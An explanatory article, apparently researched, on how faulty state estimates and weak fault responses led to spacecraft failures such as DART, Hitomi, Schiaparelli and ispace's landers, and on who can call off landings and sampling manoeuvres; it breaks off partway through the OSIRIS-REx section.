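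AstroForge lost its Odin probe in 2025 after communication problems. Its debrief, *Odin't*, reports that one ground station was transmitting with the wrong polarisation and another had the wrong pointing coordinates. A spacecraft that needs no commands would be less exposed to such mistakes. But it would also lose the usual way out of safe mode, and AstroForge has yet to show that Solo can diagnose an unexpected fault and resume work safely.

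Recovering without help from Earth from a fault that would normally put the spacecraft into safe mode would be a stronger test of this than flying without commands. Flying without commands would not be enough, because Sputnik 1 had no command receiver in 1957, and a simple mission in Earth orbit could succeed without ever meeting a serious fault.

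## When a wrong state estimate misled spacecraft in flight

Fault protection and planners both depend on an accurate state estimate. On four missions between 1998 and 2019, the software acted on a wrong value or misread a correct one. One spacecraft collided with its target, another spun until it broke apart, a third wasted about a sixth of its fuel, and a crew capsule with no one aboard failed to reach the International Space Station.

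### How software updates an estimate

Sensors are imperfect and do not always have a reading to offer. The software therefore predicts the next value from the last one and corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the software predicts that a target is 100 metres away and a sensor measures 108 metres, a gain of 0.25 makes the new estimate 102 metres. A higher gain moves the estimate closer to the measurement and lets in more sensor noise, while a lower gain keeps more of any error in the prediction.

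Many spacecraft use a Kalman filter, which calculates the gain from the uncertainties in the prediction and the measurement. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, report that NASA used such filters on well over 100 Space Shuttle flights and many other missions with no failure attributed to the filter.

Sensors occasionally produce wild readings, so engineers often add a gate, a test that discards any measurement too far from the prediction. In this invented example, a spacecraft points steadily at 0°, but its software wrongly estimates that it is drifting by 0.4° a minute. A star tracker, a camera that measures the spacecraft's attitude from the stars, takes a reading every minute. The gain is 0.5, and the gate discards readings more than 1° from the prediction.

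| Minute | Prediction | Star tracker reading | Result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4° | 25° (stray) | Discarded | 0.4° |
| 2 | 0.8° | 0° | Accepted | 0.4° |
| 3 | 0.8° | None, Earth blocks the view | | 0.8° |
| 4 | 1.2° | None, Earth blocks the view | | 1.2° |
| 5 | 1.6° | 0° | Discarded | 1.6° |
| 6 | 2.0° | 0° | Discarded | 2.0° |

In the first minute, the gate correctly rejects the stray reading, which would have moved the estimate to 12.7°. In the fifth, it rejects a correct reading because the estimate has drifted too far during the gap. The error then grows every minute, so the gate will keep rejecting correct readings. The gate measures only how far the reading and the estimate disagree, not which of them is wrong. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that an accurate reading can also fail the test because it arrives late.

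Software can count consecutive rejections and, after too many, raise an alarm or restart the filter from the measurement, though a restart helps only if its starting values are good. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend letting the ground override the gate and keeping a backup trajectory on board, unaltered by any measurement, from which the filter can restart.

### DART's collision, April 2005

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) was meant to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, but collided with it. At the moment of collision, DART's navigation software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 metres a second. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART was actually moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres a second.

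The trouble had started hours earlier. Whenever DART's estimated position differed too much from the measured one, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, enough to cause a position error of 108 metres in three minutes if nothing corrected it. The measurements should have corrected the estimate, but engineers had lowered the gain late in development without testing the change properly. The estimate therefore drifted again, and the software reset about every three minutes throughout the mission. NASA's investigators found that the original, higher gain would have stopped the repeated resets.

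The team knew about the velocity error but never installed the fix. Most members did not realise that the navigation software used the receiver's velocity at all. Their simulator modelled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so rehearsals could not reveal the problem.

DART had authority over its whole approach. Its designers built it without a way to receive commands, which they considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. Operators noticed odd navigation data before the close approach, then saw DART using far too much propellant as its thrusters kept responding to the false data, but they could not intervene.

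A laser sensor was supposed to take over near the target and begin supplying distances once DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the sensor kept supplying only directions. DART therefore aimed accurately at the satellite without a good measurement of its distance.

The collision avoidance software activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance software, so it could not work out an effective escape. The investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft sense collisions independently of their main navigation sensors.

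Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM returned to service. Less than four minutes after the collision, 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, DART began its retirement because its software calculated that the propellant was almost gone. This estimate was also wrong. About 30% remained, although that would not have been enough to complete the mission. The chief investigator, Scott Croomes, told reporters that "there was not one single cause," according to SpaceNews (2006).

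### Hitomi's spin, March 2016

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the Hitomi X-ray telescope in February 2016 and lost it five weeks later. On 26 March its software estimated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7° an hour when it was not rotating. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened, partly from simulations because the satellite was out of contact when the error began.

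Hitomi's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up these rates to get its attitude. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, called a bias, which the software estimated by comparing the calculated attitude with star tracker readings. After each large turn, the software restarted the bias estimation with a high gain so that the telescope could resume observing sooner. The estimate would jump, then settle as more readings arrived.

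This time the tracker lost its lock almost immediately, probably because it had too few bright stars. The bias estimate therefore stayed at its temporary high value of 21.7° an hour. At that rate, the attitude error passes 1° in less than three minutes, and the tracker took about four minutes to resume steady tracking. Hitomi's gate was set at 1°, so the software rejected the tracker's correct readings from then on.

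The software had authority to steer with reaction wheels, heavy wheels that turn a satellite by changing speed. It used them to cancel the imaginary rotation, which made the satellite start rotating. Once the real rotation matched the false one, the two cancelled out in the calculation, and the estimate showed the satellite as stationary. Its solar panels slowly turned away from the Sun.

A Sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the designers had chosen not to use it to check for one because it was accurate over a narrower range of angles than the telescope needed for observing, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions. The software instead calculated the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate, so its check of the Sun's position had the same error. JAXA suggests that a sensor with a wider range could have triggered a recovery once the Sun was more than 30° off. At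 Hitomi's rate of rotation, that would have taken roughly an hour and a half, leaving more than four hours before the satellite broke up.

Operators on the ground also had a chance to notice the problem. Designers had considered an automatic alarm for prolonged rejection of the star tracker, but left the matter to operators without properly explaining the procedure. Overseas stations received telemetry showing low power and abnormal temperatures three times that morning, but operators were using those passes only to measure the satellite's distance and did not check its condition.

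Meanwhile the wheels were accumulating momentum. The magnetic devices that should have removed it did not work properly because the attitude was wrong. Shortly after 10 a.m. Japanese time, about six hours after the error began, the wheels reached their limit and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

This last defence was better designed than the check on the Sun's direction. It switched to backup gyroscopes and a backup computer, and it used the Sun sensor. But it depended on thruster settings that operators had uploaded on 28 February. An employee of a support company had copied numbers from one software tool into another without knowing that negative values had to be changed to positive ones. The tools had no manual, the company did not run the new settings through its simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that the company had done so. Thruster firings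 meant to slow the spin therefore sped it up. By JAXA's estimate, the solar panels broke off at about 10:37.

With correct settings, the thrusters would probably have easily stopped a rotation of 22° an hour and turned the solar panels back to the Sun. The false estimate had interrupted the mission, and the faulty response to it then destroyed the satellite.

### NEAR's aborted burn, December 1998

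NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous probe (NEAR) had to fire its main engine for 15 minutes on 20 December 1998 to catch up with the asteroid Eros. Software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second because it had detected a sideways acceleration above its safety limit, which it treated as a sign that the engine was pushing the spacecraft off course.

The measurement was probably correct, but the engine was healthy. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999) explain in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* that the engine normally started with a jolt. The jolt in this burn probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared, above the limit of 0.10 that engineers had set. The engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but the team had not recognised its importance. The software could have ignored the accelerometers for the first moments of the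 burn or averaged their readings over a longer period.

NEAR's software had the authority to abort the burn, which it needed because a signal took almost 21 minutes to reach Earth, longer than the whole burn. It could also put the probe into safe mode and fire its thrusters to stop unwanted rotation. Its use of this second authority did far more harm than the abort.

The prepared abort script lacked the command to return attitude control from the thrusters to the reaction wheels. The thrusters began turning the probe towards the Sun at about 1° a second. The script then cut their power, and the wheels could not stop the turn in time. The software later fired the thrusters to remove the excess momentum, but they stayed powered for a few seconds after each firing. Because of the missing command, the software used the thrusters during those seconds to correct the probe's attitude, which gave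 it a new push.

To stop the excessive firing, onboard rules switched between two control computers every 300 seconds. The problem continued for hours, even though the first switch also restored control by the wheels, which should have ended it. After five switches the rules reached a built-in limit, a common guard against false alarms, and stopped intervening while the fault was still active. One firing session then lasted over 1,000 seconds.

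In all, NEAR used 29 kilograms of fuel and was out of contact for 27 hours. Low voltage also switched off its data recorders, which erased the detailed record. Hoffman and colleagues ran more than 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, including one that treated a wheel spinning at full speed as stationary. None of this fully explained why the recovery took so long. The simulated probe recovered much sooner unless the investigators introduced another fault, such as gyroscope noise seven to ten times the level measured on NEAR in flight.

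The missing command is easier to explain, although the investigators could not establish when or why it disappeared from the script, which had contained it for the 1997 burn. Before the aborted burn, the team had simulated the planned firing, but not an abort, on its most complete simulator. Every abort it simulated afterwards showed the script's disastrous effect.

NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December and took more than 1,000 pictures. A second attempt at the burn succeeded on 3 January 1999 and put the probe on course to arrive 13 months late. It then spent a year in orbit around Eros (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

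The faulty response was the main cause of the delay. A spare burn for the following day was already on board, and Hoffman and colleagues think NEAR could probably have used one of its backup opportunities and reached orbit in January 1999 if the script had been correct.

### Starliner's clock, December 2019

Boeing's Starliner capsule had fewer decisions to make than the other three spacecraft. After separating from its Atlas V rocket on an uncrewed test flight, it was supposed to perform a few manoeuvres at times set by a mission clock. The clock was wrong, so the software acted as if the capsule were at a different point in the flight.

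According to NASA, a coding error made Starliner copy the time from its rocket before the rocket had set the correct time in the final part of the countdown. In terms of the estimator equation, Starliner accepted a single measurement with a gain of 1, with no gate to reject it or second reading to correct it.

In reality, the capsule had just separated and needed to fire its thrusters to reach the right orbit. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the clock error prevented the guidance software from calculating this burn. Controllers tried to take over, but radio interference intermittently disrupted their command link, so they could not correct the problem in time for Starliner to reach the space station as planned.

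A Boeing official acknowledged in Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* that more thorough testing could have found the clock error before launch. In flight, the software could have checked the clock against an event with known timing, such as separation from the rocket. If the mismatch was large, the capsule could have timed the burn from separation instead.

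The failure prompted NASA and Boeing to look for similar errors in later phases of the flight. They found one in the software for separating the crew module from the service module, which carries the main thrusters, and corrected it before the separation. Controllers were more useful here than during the missed burn because they had time to review the code and send a correction.

### Less authority or an independent check

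Each mission had an error in the state estimate or in how the software interpreted a reading, and also a weakness in the response. The error and the weakness have different remedies.

| Mission | Error in the estimate | Weakness in the response | Less authority | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Wrong distance and speed | Collision avoidance relied on the same data | Would have helped | Would have helped |
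| Hitomi | False rotation | Thruster settings with the wrong sign | Might have helped | Would have helped |
| NEAR | Normal jolt treated as a fault | Command missing from the abort script | Only as a limit on fuel | Would have helped less than a better threshold |
| Starliner | Wrong mission time | Burn depended on one clock | Would not have helped | Would have helped |

The case for less authority is strongest for DART. Its operators had seen warning signs for hours, and if the spacecraft had been required to wait for approval before its final approach, they could have called the approach off. This would have required a command receiver and made the demonstration less autonomous, but even without that restriction, DART met none of its 14 objectives for close operations.

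Hitomi had to control its own attitude because its main ground station could reach it only five times a day. JAXA could still have limited large turns to times when operators could monitor the result. The star trackers had behaved abnormally 19 times since launch and engineers had not finished adjusting them, yet operators let the satellite turn just before it went out of contact. If they had been able to monitor it after the turn, they might have seen the false rotation within minutes.

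Waiting for ground controllers would have made matters worse for NEAR and Starliner. NEAR was too far away for anyone to supervise the burn, and Starliner's controllers had an unreliable link. A firm limit on how much fuel NEAR could use without permission might have preserved some of its fuel margin. Such a limit is also risky because a tumbling spacecraft that is not allowed to fire its thrusters can run out of power.

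Independent checks look like the better remedy overall, but they also raise false alarms. Hitomi's designers left out the Sun sensor because they feared needless interruptions, and NEAR's acceleration limit caused one. A check's sensitivity should therefore depend on what happens after it fires. With a sound abort script, NEAR's false alarm might have delayed it by only a day or so, and engineers could reasonably have accepted that risk to protect the spacecraft from a faulty engine. The same risk is harder to accept for a lander close to the ground, which rarely has time to try again.

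## When a wrong state estimate misled landers

A lander gets one attempt, which lasts minutes. In 1999, NASA expected Mars Polar Lander to take about five and a half minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, too short for help from Earth. Even during a Moon landing, when the signal delay is short, controllers need time to recognise a problem and decide what to do.

Many of the steps are also irreversible. A lander cannot reattach its parachute, and if its engines stop near the ground, it may hit the surface before they can restart. The software takes these steps when an estimate crosses a threshold or a sensor detects contact. A wrong estimate can therefore start the next phase too early, or keep the lander in the current one until its fuel runs out.

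Four landers crashed between 1999 and 2025. Three crashed probably or certainly because their software had wrong information about contact or height, and the fourth crashed because its height readings came too late. Japan's SLIM lander had an accurate state estimate when it lost almost half its thrust, and it reached the ground at walking pace.

### Mars Polar Lander and the remembered touchdown

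Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting as planned when it turned to enter the atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The project had saved money by leaving out telemetry during the descent, so investigators had to infer the cause from the design, the code, and tests on similar hardware. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) finds little doubt about the probable cause: the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground because it had recorded a false touchdown a minute earlier.

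The lander's three legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software read the sensors 100 times a second, and two touchdown readings in a row from one leg set a flag for that leg. The jolt of unfolding could produce two such readings in a row.

| Event | Sensor reading | Stored flag | Effect on the engines |
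|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at 1,500 m | "Touchdown" for a few hundredths of a second | Changes to "true" | None, because cut-off is still disabled |
| Legs stop moving | "No touchdown" | Stays "true" | None |
| Radar detects 40 m | "No touchdown" | Stays "true" | The software enables cut-off and stops the engines |

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped. Falling 40 metres in Martian gravity would have raised that to about 22 metres a second, or √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40). The planned speed for the last few metres was 2.4 metres a second, according to the mission's web page, *Mars Polar Lander*.

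The software checked the sensors at 40 metres and would have ignored any that already indicated touchdown. This protected the lander from a sensor that was stuck on, and the team had tested that case successfully. But the check used only current readings, so a sensor that had briefly given a false signal earlier would pass even though the flag from that signal was still in memory. The code lacked one line to clear the flag. Engineers later added that line for a lander planned for 2001.

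Requiring a longer signal would not have solved the problem. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. JPL reported that the false signals in leg tests lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five in a row to rule it out, which could take the full 50 milliseconds. Requiring two legs to agree would not have been reliable either. In one of two tests with the 2001 lander's legs, two of the three legs gave false signals long enough to set the flag.

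Height was the better safeguard, and the system requirements included it. The software was not to use the sensors until the lander had descended to 12 metres, later changed to 40. This rule was left out of the software requirements, so nobody tested for it. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors before atmospheric entry to keep the processor load constant, because of problems on earlier missions.

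Engineers missed at least two chances to find the error. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and registered nothing. The technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. In late 1999, a team of more than 50 experts listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the builder's description of the software satisfied them. An engineer discovered the flaw only after the loss, while testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed a touchdown button too early and released it, but the software still shut down the engines prematurely later in the test.

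In both tests with the 2001 lander's legs, at least one leg would have caused an early engine shutdown. This is strong evidence that the flaw would have destroyed Mars Polar Lander if the spacecraft got that far in its descent, but without telemetry nobody can confirm that it did. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) also called an early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached that point.

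### Schiaparelli and the negative altitude

ESA's test lander Schiaparelli transmitted data during its descent to Mars on 19 October 2016, so its investigators had far more evidence. The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung so fast that its rotation sensor saturated, meaning it reached the top of its range.

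The sensor set a flag to mark the saturation. While the flag was set, for about a second, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), puts the resulting error at about 165°, which meant the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

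The project had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At the same rate of rotation, a flag that short would have produced an error of only 2 or 3 degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen thinks the landing would probably have succeeded. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered.

The error did no harm until the radar came on almost a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the height. For a lander hanging upright, a distance of 4,000 metres is also its height. With an estimated tilt of 165°, the calculated height is 4,000 × cos 165°, or about −3,900 metres.

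| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data after a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and rear cover |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at a height of about 3.7 kilometres |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres a second |

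The consistency check, which compared the radar data with the software's own estimate, failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause such a failure. Since a landing was impossible without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after five seconds. The software therefore combined a correct distance with a wrong attitude, and it did not check whether the resulting height was possible.

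Schiaparelli's thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, but they stopped after three. The software was designed to shut them off when the lander's estimated energy per kilogram, ½*v*² + *gh*, fell below a threshold. At an assumed speed of 80 metres a second, the kinetic energy was 3,200 joules per kilogram, but the wrongly estimated height of −3,900 metres gave a potential energy of about −14,400 joules per kilogram, putting the total far below the threshold. The software also switched to surface mode and started the instruments while the lander was still falling.

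The project should have anticipated the swinging. NASA's more detailed parachute model produced many cases with rotation rates above the sensor's limit, and ESA's simulations had shown that rates above 150° a second were possible. But the project's model left out the pulsing of a parachute's open area at supersonic speed, which Tolker-Nielsen says is enough to explain the swinging.

### A crater rim mistaken for a sensor fault

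The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because of a check meant to protect it. The lander began its descent from 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japanese time and was due to touch down at about 01:43. Moon Monday reports that on the way down it crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about three kilometres.

The height sensor measured the drop correctly. ispace (2023) explains that the software rejected the reading because it differed too much from the estimated altitude, and then blocked all further altitude data from the sensor. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. A similar filter had rejected correct star tracker readings on Hitomi.

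The altitude estimate reached zero when the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander was upright and descending at less than one metre a second, as it should have been just above the ground. It continued like this until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A fall of five kilometres in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres a second.

Controllers saw nothing unusual until the scheduled landing time, presumably because they relied on the same altitude estimate. A short signal delay helps little if the telemetry contains the same error as the software.

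The first reading beyond a cliff can look just like the first reading from a broken sensor, but the later ones may not. In an invented example, a lander descends at 30 metres a second and measures its height once a second:

| Second | Measured height | Change since the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 m | |
| 2 | 5,970 m | −30 m |
| 3 | 8,940 m | +2,970 m |
| 4 | 8,910 m | −30 m |
| 5 | 8,880 m | −30 m |

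After the jump, the readings again fall at the rate expected from the lander's speed. A sensor producing random values would not show this pattern, so the software could accept the new height after several matching readings. However, a sensor that suddenly developed a constant error would also pass this test. A terrain map that included the rim would be a stronger safeguard, because the software could use it to predict the jump.

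ispace had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A limit that is safe over a plain can be too strict over a crater rim. By changing the site, the company had changed what counted as a plausible reading.

### Height readings that came too late

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. It had descended from 100 kilometres to 20 before its main engine began braking, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Lunar Landing Failure for ispace*. Its laser range finder gave no valid height until it was less than half a mile (800 metres) up, well below the altitude at which the readings should have begun, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports.

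By then the lander was going too fast. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that telemetry ended at 193 metres, with the lander moving at 42 metres per second. At that speed it was less than five seconds from the surface. Stopping in time would have required a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², nearly three times lunar gravity, on top of the thrust needed to counter the lander's weight.

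ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software, propulsion and power supply as causes. It also found no sign that the range finder had been pointing the wrong way. The company concluded that the device had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Officials added that the software corrections from the first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025).

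ispace's HAKUTO-R Mission 2 lander evidently had no other sensor that could replace its faulty range finder in time. An outside task force with members from NASA, JAXA and ESA therefore examined more than the range finder. Its seven recommendations, reported in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include better fault detection, more resources for testing and using remaining fuel to make a landing less risky. The task force also called for terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position by comparing camera images with a stored map. ispace plans to install such a system with help from JAXA, which had already used one on SLIM.

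### SLIM's landing on one engine

JAXA's SLIM landed on the Moon on 20 January 2024. Sakai (2024), in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing*, reports that all 14 comparisons between the lander's pictures and its maps were correct. In one area, the comparisons changed the estimated altitude by about a kilometre and the horizontal position by 200 metres, and the lander recalculated its path at once. A large correction therefore does not always indicate a fault. Computers on the ground repeated the comparisons with a slower, more thorough method, in case the onboard version failed.

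SLIM was hovering about 50 metres up, probably within three or four metres of its target, when one of its two main engines apparently lost its nozzle. Total thrust fell to about 55%. The remaining engine could only just support the lander's weight. It also pushed SLIM sideways, because the two engines were set up to cancel each other's sideways thrust.

At the end of the hover, the software detected that something was wrong and changed mode. It kept the engine firing, tilted the lander to reduce the drift and continued with the landing sequence. It also released two small probes at a height of about five metres.

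SLIM touched down about 55 metres east of its target, 34 seconds after the failure. Its vertical speed was 1.4 metres a second, slower than the planned minimum of 1.8, but its sideways speed and attitude were outside the limits. It tipped over as a result and came to rest with its engines pointing up and its solar panels facing away from the Sun. Controllers downloaded the landing data and took pictures before disconnecting the battery at 12% charge.

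SLIM's state estimate was good, so its landing does not prove that a lander can survive a wrong one. Its estimates of height and drift were accurate enough for the software to respond to the loss of thrust, and the designers had programmed it to carry on landing. The second engine was just as important, because no change of mode could have prevented a hard impact if the remaining thrust had been much lower than the lander's weight.

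### Choosing checks for irreversible steps

The simplest remedy is to enable a trigger only when the event it detects could have happened. Mars Polar Lander only partly had this protection. Its software could not stop the engines above 40 metres, but it could still record a touchdown signal there. It should have discarded all leg sensor readings from before the lander reached that height.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends several plausibility checks for later landers:

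- Altitude cannot be negative.
- Altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- Vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity.
- Measurements should roughly match the timeline predicted before the flight.

The first check would have exposed Schiaparelli's error directly. The timeline could also have revealed it, because the thrusters stopped 71 seconds before the expected landing.

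The second check is riskier if designers turn it into a general limit on sudden changes. A lander cannot be below the ground its radar is measuring, so designers can safely reject impossible values like that. But the measured height can correctly jump by kilometres, as it did at Atlas crater, and a limit on jumps would have rejected that reading, just as ispace's filter did. Designers therefore need a way to accept unlikely values that later prove correct.

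A check also has to trigger the right response. The software on Schiaparelli and on ispace's first lander detected a conflict between the estimate and the height sensor. Schiaparelli's software went on to use the sensor's readings, while ispace's permanently rejected them. Both landers crashed because their teams had planned for a faulty sensor but not for a wrong estimate.

Another source of information can help the software decide which value is wrong. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had really been upside down. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the radar could have measured the lander's tilt in two directions, and that a soft landing might still have been possible with suitable backup modes. But such modes require money and testing time, and Schiaparelli's project was short of both.

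The inquiries also recommended broader simulations and tests. All three teams had simulated or tested their landings, but had left out what went wrong in flight: a brief sensor signal, a pulsating parachute and a crater rim. Running more of the same simulations would not have helped. Tolker-Nielsen asks for worst-case analysis as well as random variation, and JPL asks for fault injection, in which testers deliberately feed errors into the software.

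Fault injection lets engineers test an error without predicting its cause. They could have set Schiaparelli's estimated attitude wrong by 165° without knowing anything about parachutes, and seen the software release the parachute and stop the thrusters. The engineer who pressed the touchdown button too early on the 2001 lander accidentally ran this kind of test.

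## Who can call off a landing, a sampling or a docking

A lander that has released its parachute has to come down somewhere. A spacecraft approaching an asteroid or a space station can usually stop and back away, so engineers can prepare an abort. Onboard software usually makes the decision, but on some missions people can order the same retreat. An abort has four parts:

- a condition that makes it too risky to continue
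- a decision maker, which may be software, ground controllers or a crew
- a deadline, after which it is too late to stop
- a safer state that the spacecraft can reach and remain in

An onboard abort needs reliable data and a working abort script. DART's collision avoidance software activated before the spacecraft hit its target satellite, but it had no reliable data for finding an escape. NEAR's faulty abort script kept the probe from reaching a safe state for hours.

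| | Landing on Mars | Sampling an asteroid | Docking with a space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical condition | Dangerous ground ahead | A boulder at the predicted contact point, or a failed distance sensor | Departure from the approach corridor |
| Decision maker | Software | Ground controllers at first, then software | Software, ground controllers or the crew |
| Deadline | Before entry into the atmosphere | Shortly before contact | Shortly before contact |
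| Safer state | None, only a safer place to land | A drift away from the asteroid | A safe distance from the station |

People on Earth have to call off a manoeuvre earlier than onboard software does because their commands take time to arrive. Japan's Hayabusa2 probe was scheduled to touch the asteroid Ryugu at 8:06 a.m. Japanese time on 22 February 2019 (JAXA, 2019), and signals took 19 minutes each way. To prevent the touchdown, controllers would have had to send a command by 7:47, using data that had left the probe by 7:28. Only software could have responded to anything that went wrong in the last 38 minutes. The controllers planned to make their last decision on whether to continue at 6:02, when the probe was due to be more than 250 metres up.

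### Landing: a choice of place

Perseverance flew straight from Earth into the Martian atmosphere in February 2021, and it had no engine that could have taken it back to space. Its software could not call off the landing, but it could choose where to land. It did this with terrain-relative navigation, the map-matching method that SLIM later used on the Moon:

1. Engineers on Earth prepared two maps from pictures taken in orbit. One showed landmarks, and the other rated how dangerous each patch of ground was.
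2. While the rover hung from its parachute, a camera photographed the ground. The computer matched parts of the pictures to the landmark map and combined the matches with motion measurements to calculate the rover's position.
3. The software searched the hazard map for the safest point within reach and made it the target.
4. The rocket-powered descent stage separated from the parachute, flew to that point and lowered the rover to the ground.

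Suppose the lander can move up to 600 metres sideways. A patch 200 metres away has a 97% chance of a safe landing, one 500 metres away has 99%, and one 1,500 metres away has 99.9%. The software chooses the patch at 500 metres because the safest one is out of reach. A delay in determining the lander's position would shrink the area it can reach, so each possible target has its own deadline.

Before the landing, NASA engineers put the chance of success in Jezero Crater at 80 to 85% without this system and about 99% with it. One successful landing is consistent with either figure, so the evidence for the improvement comes from simulations and tests. The software also cannot avoid hazards missing from its map, which is made from orbital pictures that do not show the smallest rocks.

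China's Chang'e 3 lander used its own sensors to detect hazards when it landed on the Moon in December 2013. It first used camera images to avoid large obstacles. About 100 metres above the ground, it hovered while a laser scanner measured the terrain. The software then selected a smooth spot and steered the lander towards it as it descended further.

Hovering gives the software time to look for a safe spot, but it uses fuel. In lunar gravity of 1.6 metres per second squared, a 1,000-kilogram lander with an engine exhaust speed of 3,000 metres a second burns about half a kilogram of propellant every second to hover (1,000 × 1.6 ÷ 3,000), or 32 kilograms a minute. Once it has used its reserve, it has to land even if the scanner hasn't found a safe spot.

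A hover therefore delays the landing but doesn't enable the lander to return to orbit. The Apollo lunar module's crew could return by leaving its lower half behind and using a separate engine. Robotic landers rarely carry the extra engine and fuel. Dragonfly, the rotorcraft that NASA plans to send to Saturn's moon Titan, will instead be able to fly away from a bad site.

Engineers are still developing sensors and software for choosing a landing site. In November, NASA (2026) reported promising results from flying a guidance and navigation payload called SPLICE (Safe and Precise Landing – Integrated Capabilities Evolution) on an Alta-X drone. Drones are a cheap way to find navigation errors because they can repeat an approach many times. They cannot reproduce some conditions of a real descent, such as the swinging under a parachute that led to Schiaparelli's navigation error. Drone tests also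 differ from a real descent because a drone in trouble can climb again.

### OSIRIS-REx and its hazard map

OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu for a few seconds on 20 October 2020 and then fired its thrusters to back away. Every sampling attempt was meant to end with this manoeuvre, so the software could abort by starting it before contact.

The team added the hazard-map abort during the mission because Bennu was so rough. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) explains that engineers had designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point, but the largest clear areas on Bennu were only 4 metres in radius. Analysis also showed that the spacecraft might tip by up to 25° on contact and hit a boulder as it backed away.

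The spacecraft navigated with Natural Feature Tracking, a form of terrain-relative navigation described in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman et al., 2022). The software used terrain models to render how known features should look, then matched the renderings to new camera images to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity. It then projected the path forward to predict where the sampling arm would touch the surface.

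At 5 metres, the software compared this predicted point with the hazard map, according to NASA's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020). If the point lay in a dangerous area, the spacecraft would back away. It was descending at 10 centimetres a second, so it had about 50 seconds before contact. A check at half a metre could have used a more accurate prediction but would have left only five seconds to reverse course.

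The descent also needed the ground team's approval to begin. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (2020) describes how controllers would upload all the commands and then send a separate "GO" to start. After that they could only watch, and because of the signal delay, the spacecraft had already touched Bennu and left by the time they learned it had descended past 5 metres.

*Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, reports that the team made the map on the ground and uploaded it before the attempt. People also set the map's limit. The version that Burns and Lauretta show for the chosen site forbids contact wherever the chance of damaging the spacecraft exceeds 0.5%. A stricter limit would have enlarged the forbidden areas and made an abort more likely. Burns, the project manager, was responsible for the spacecraft's safety, and Lauretta, the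 principal investigator, for the science. The head of NASA's science directorate had to agree to the most important decisions.

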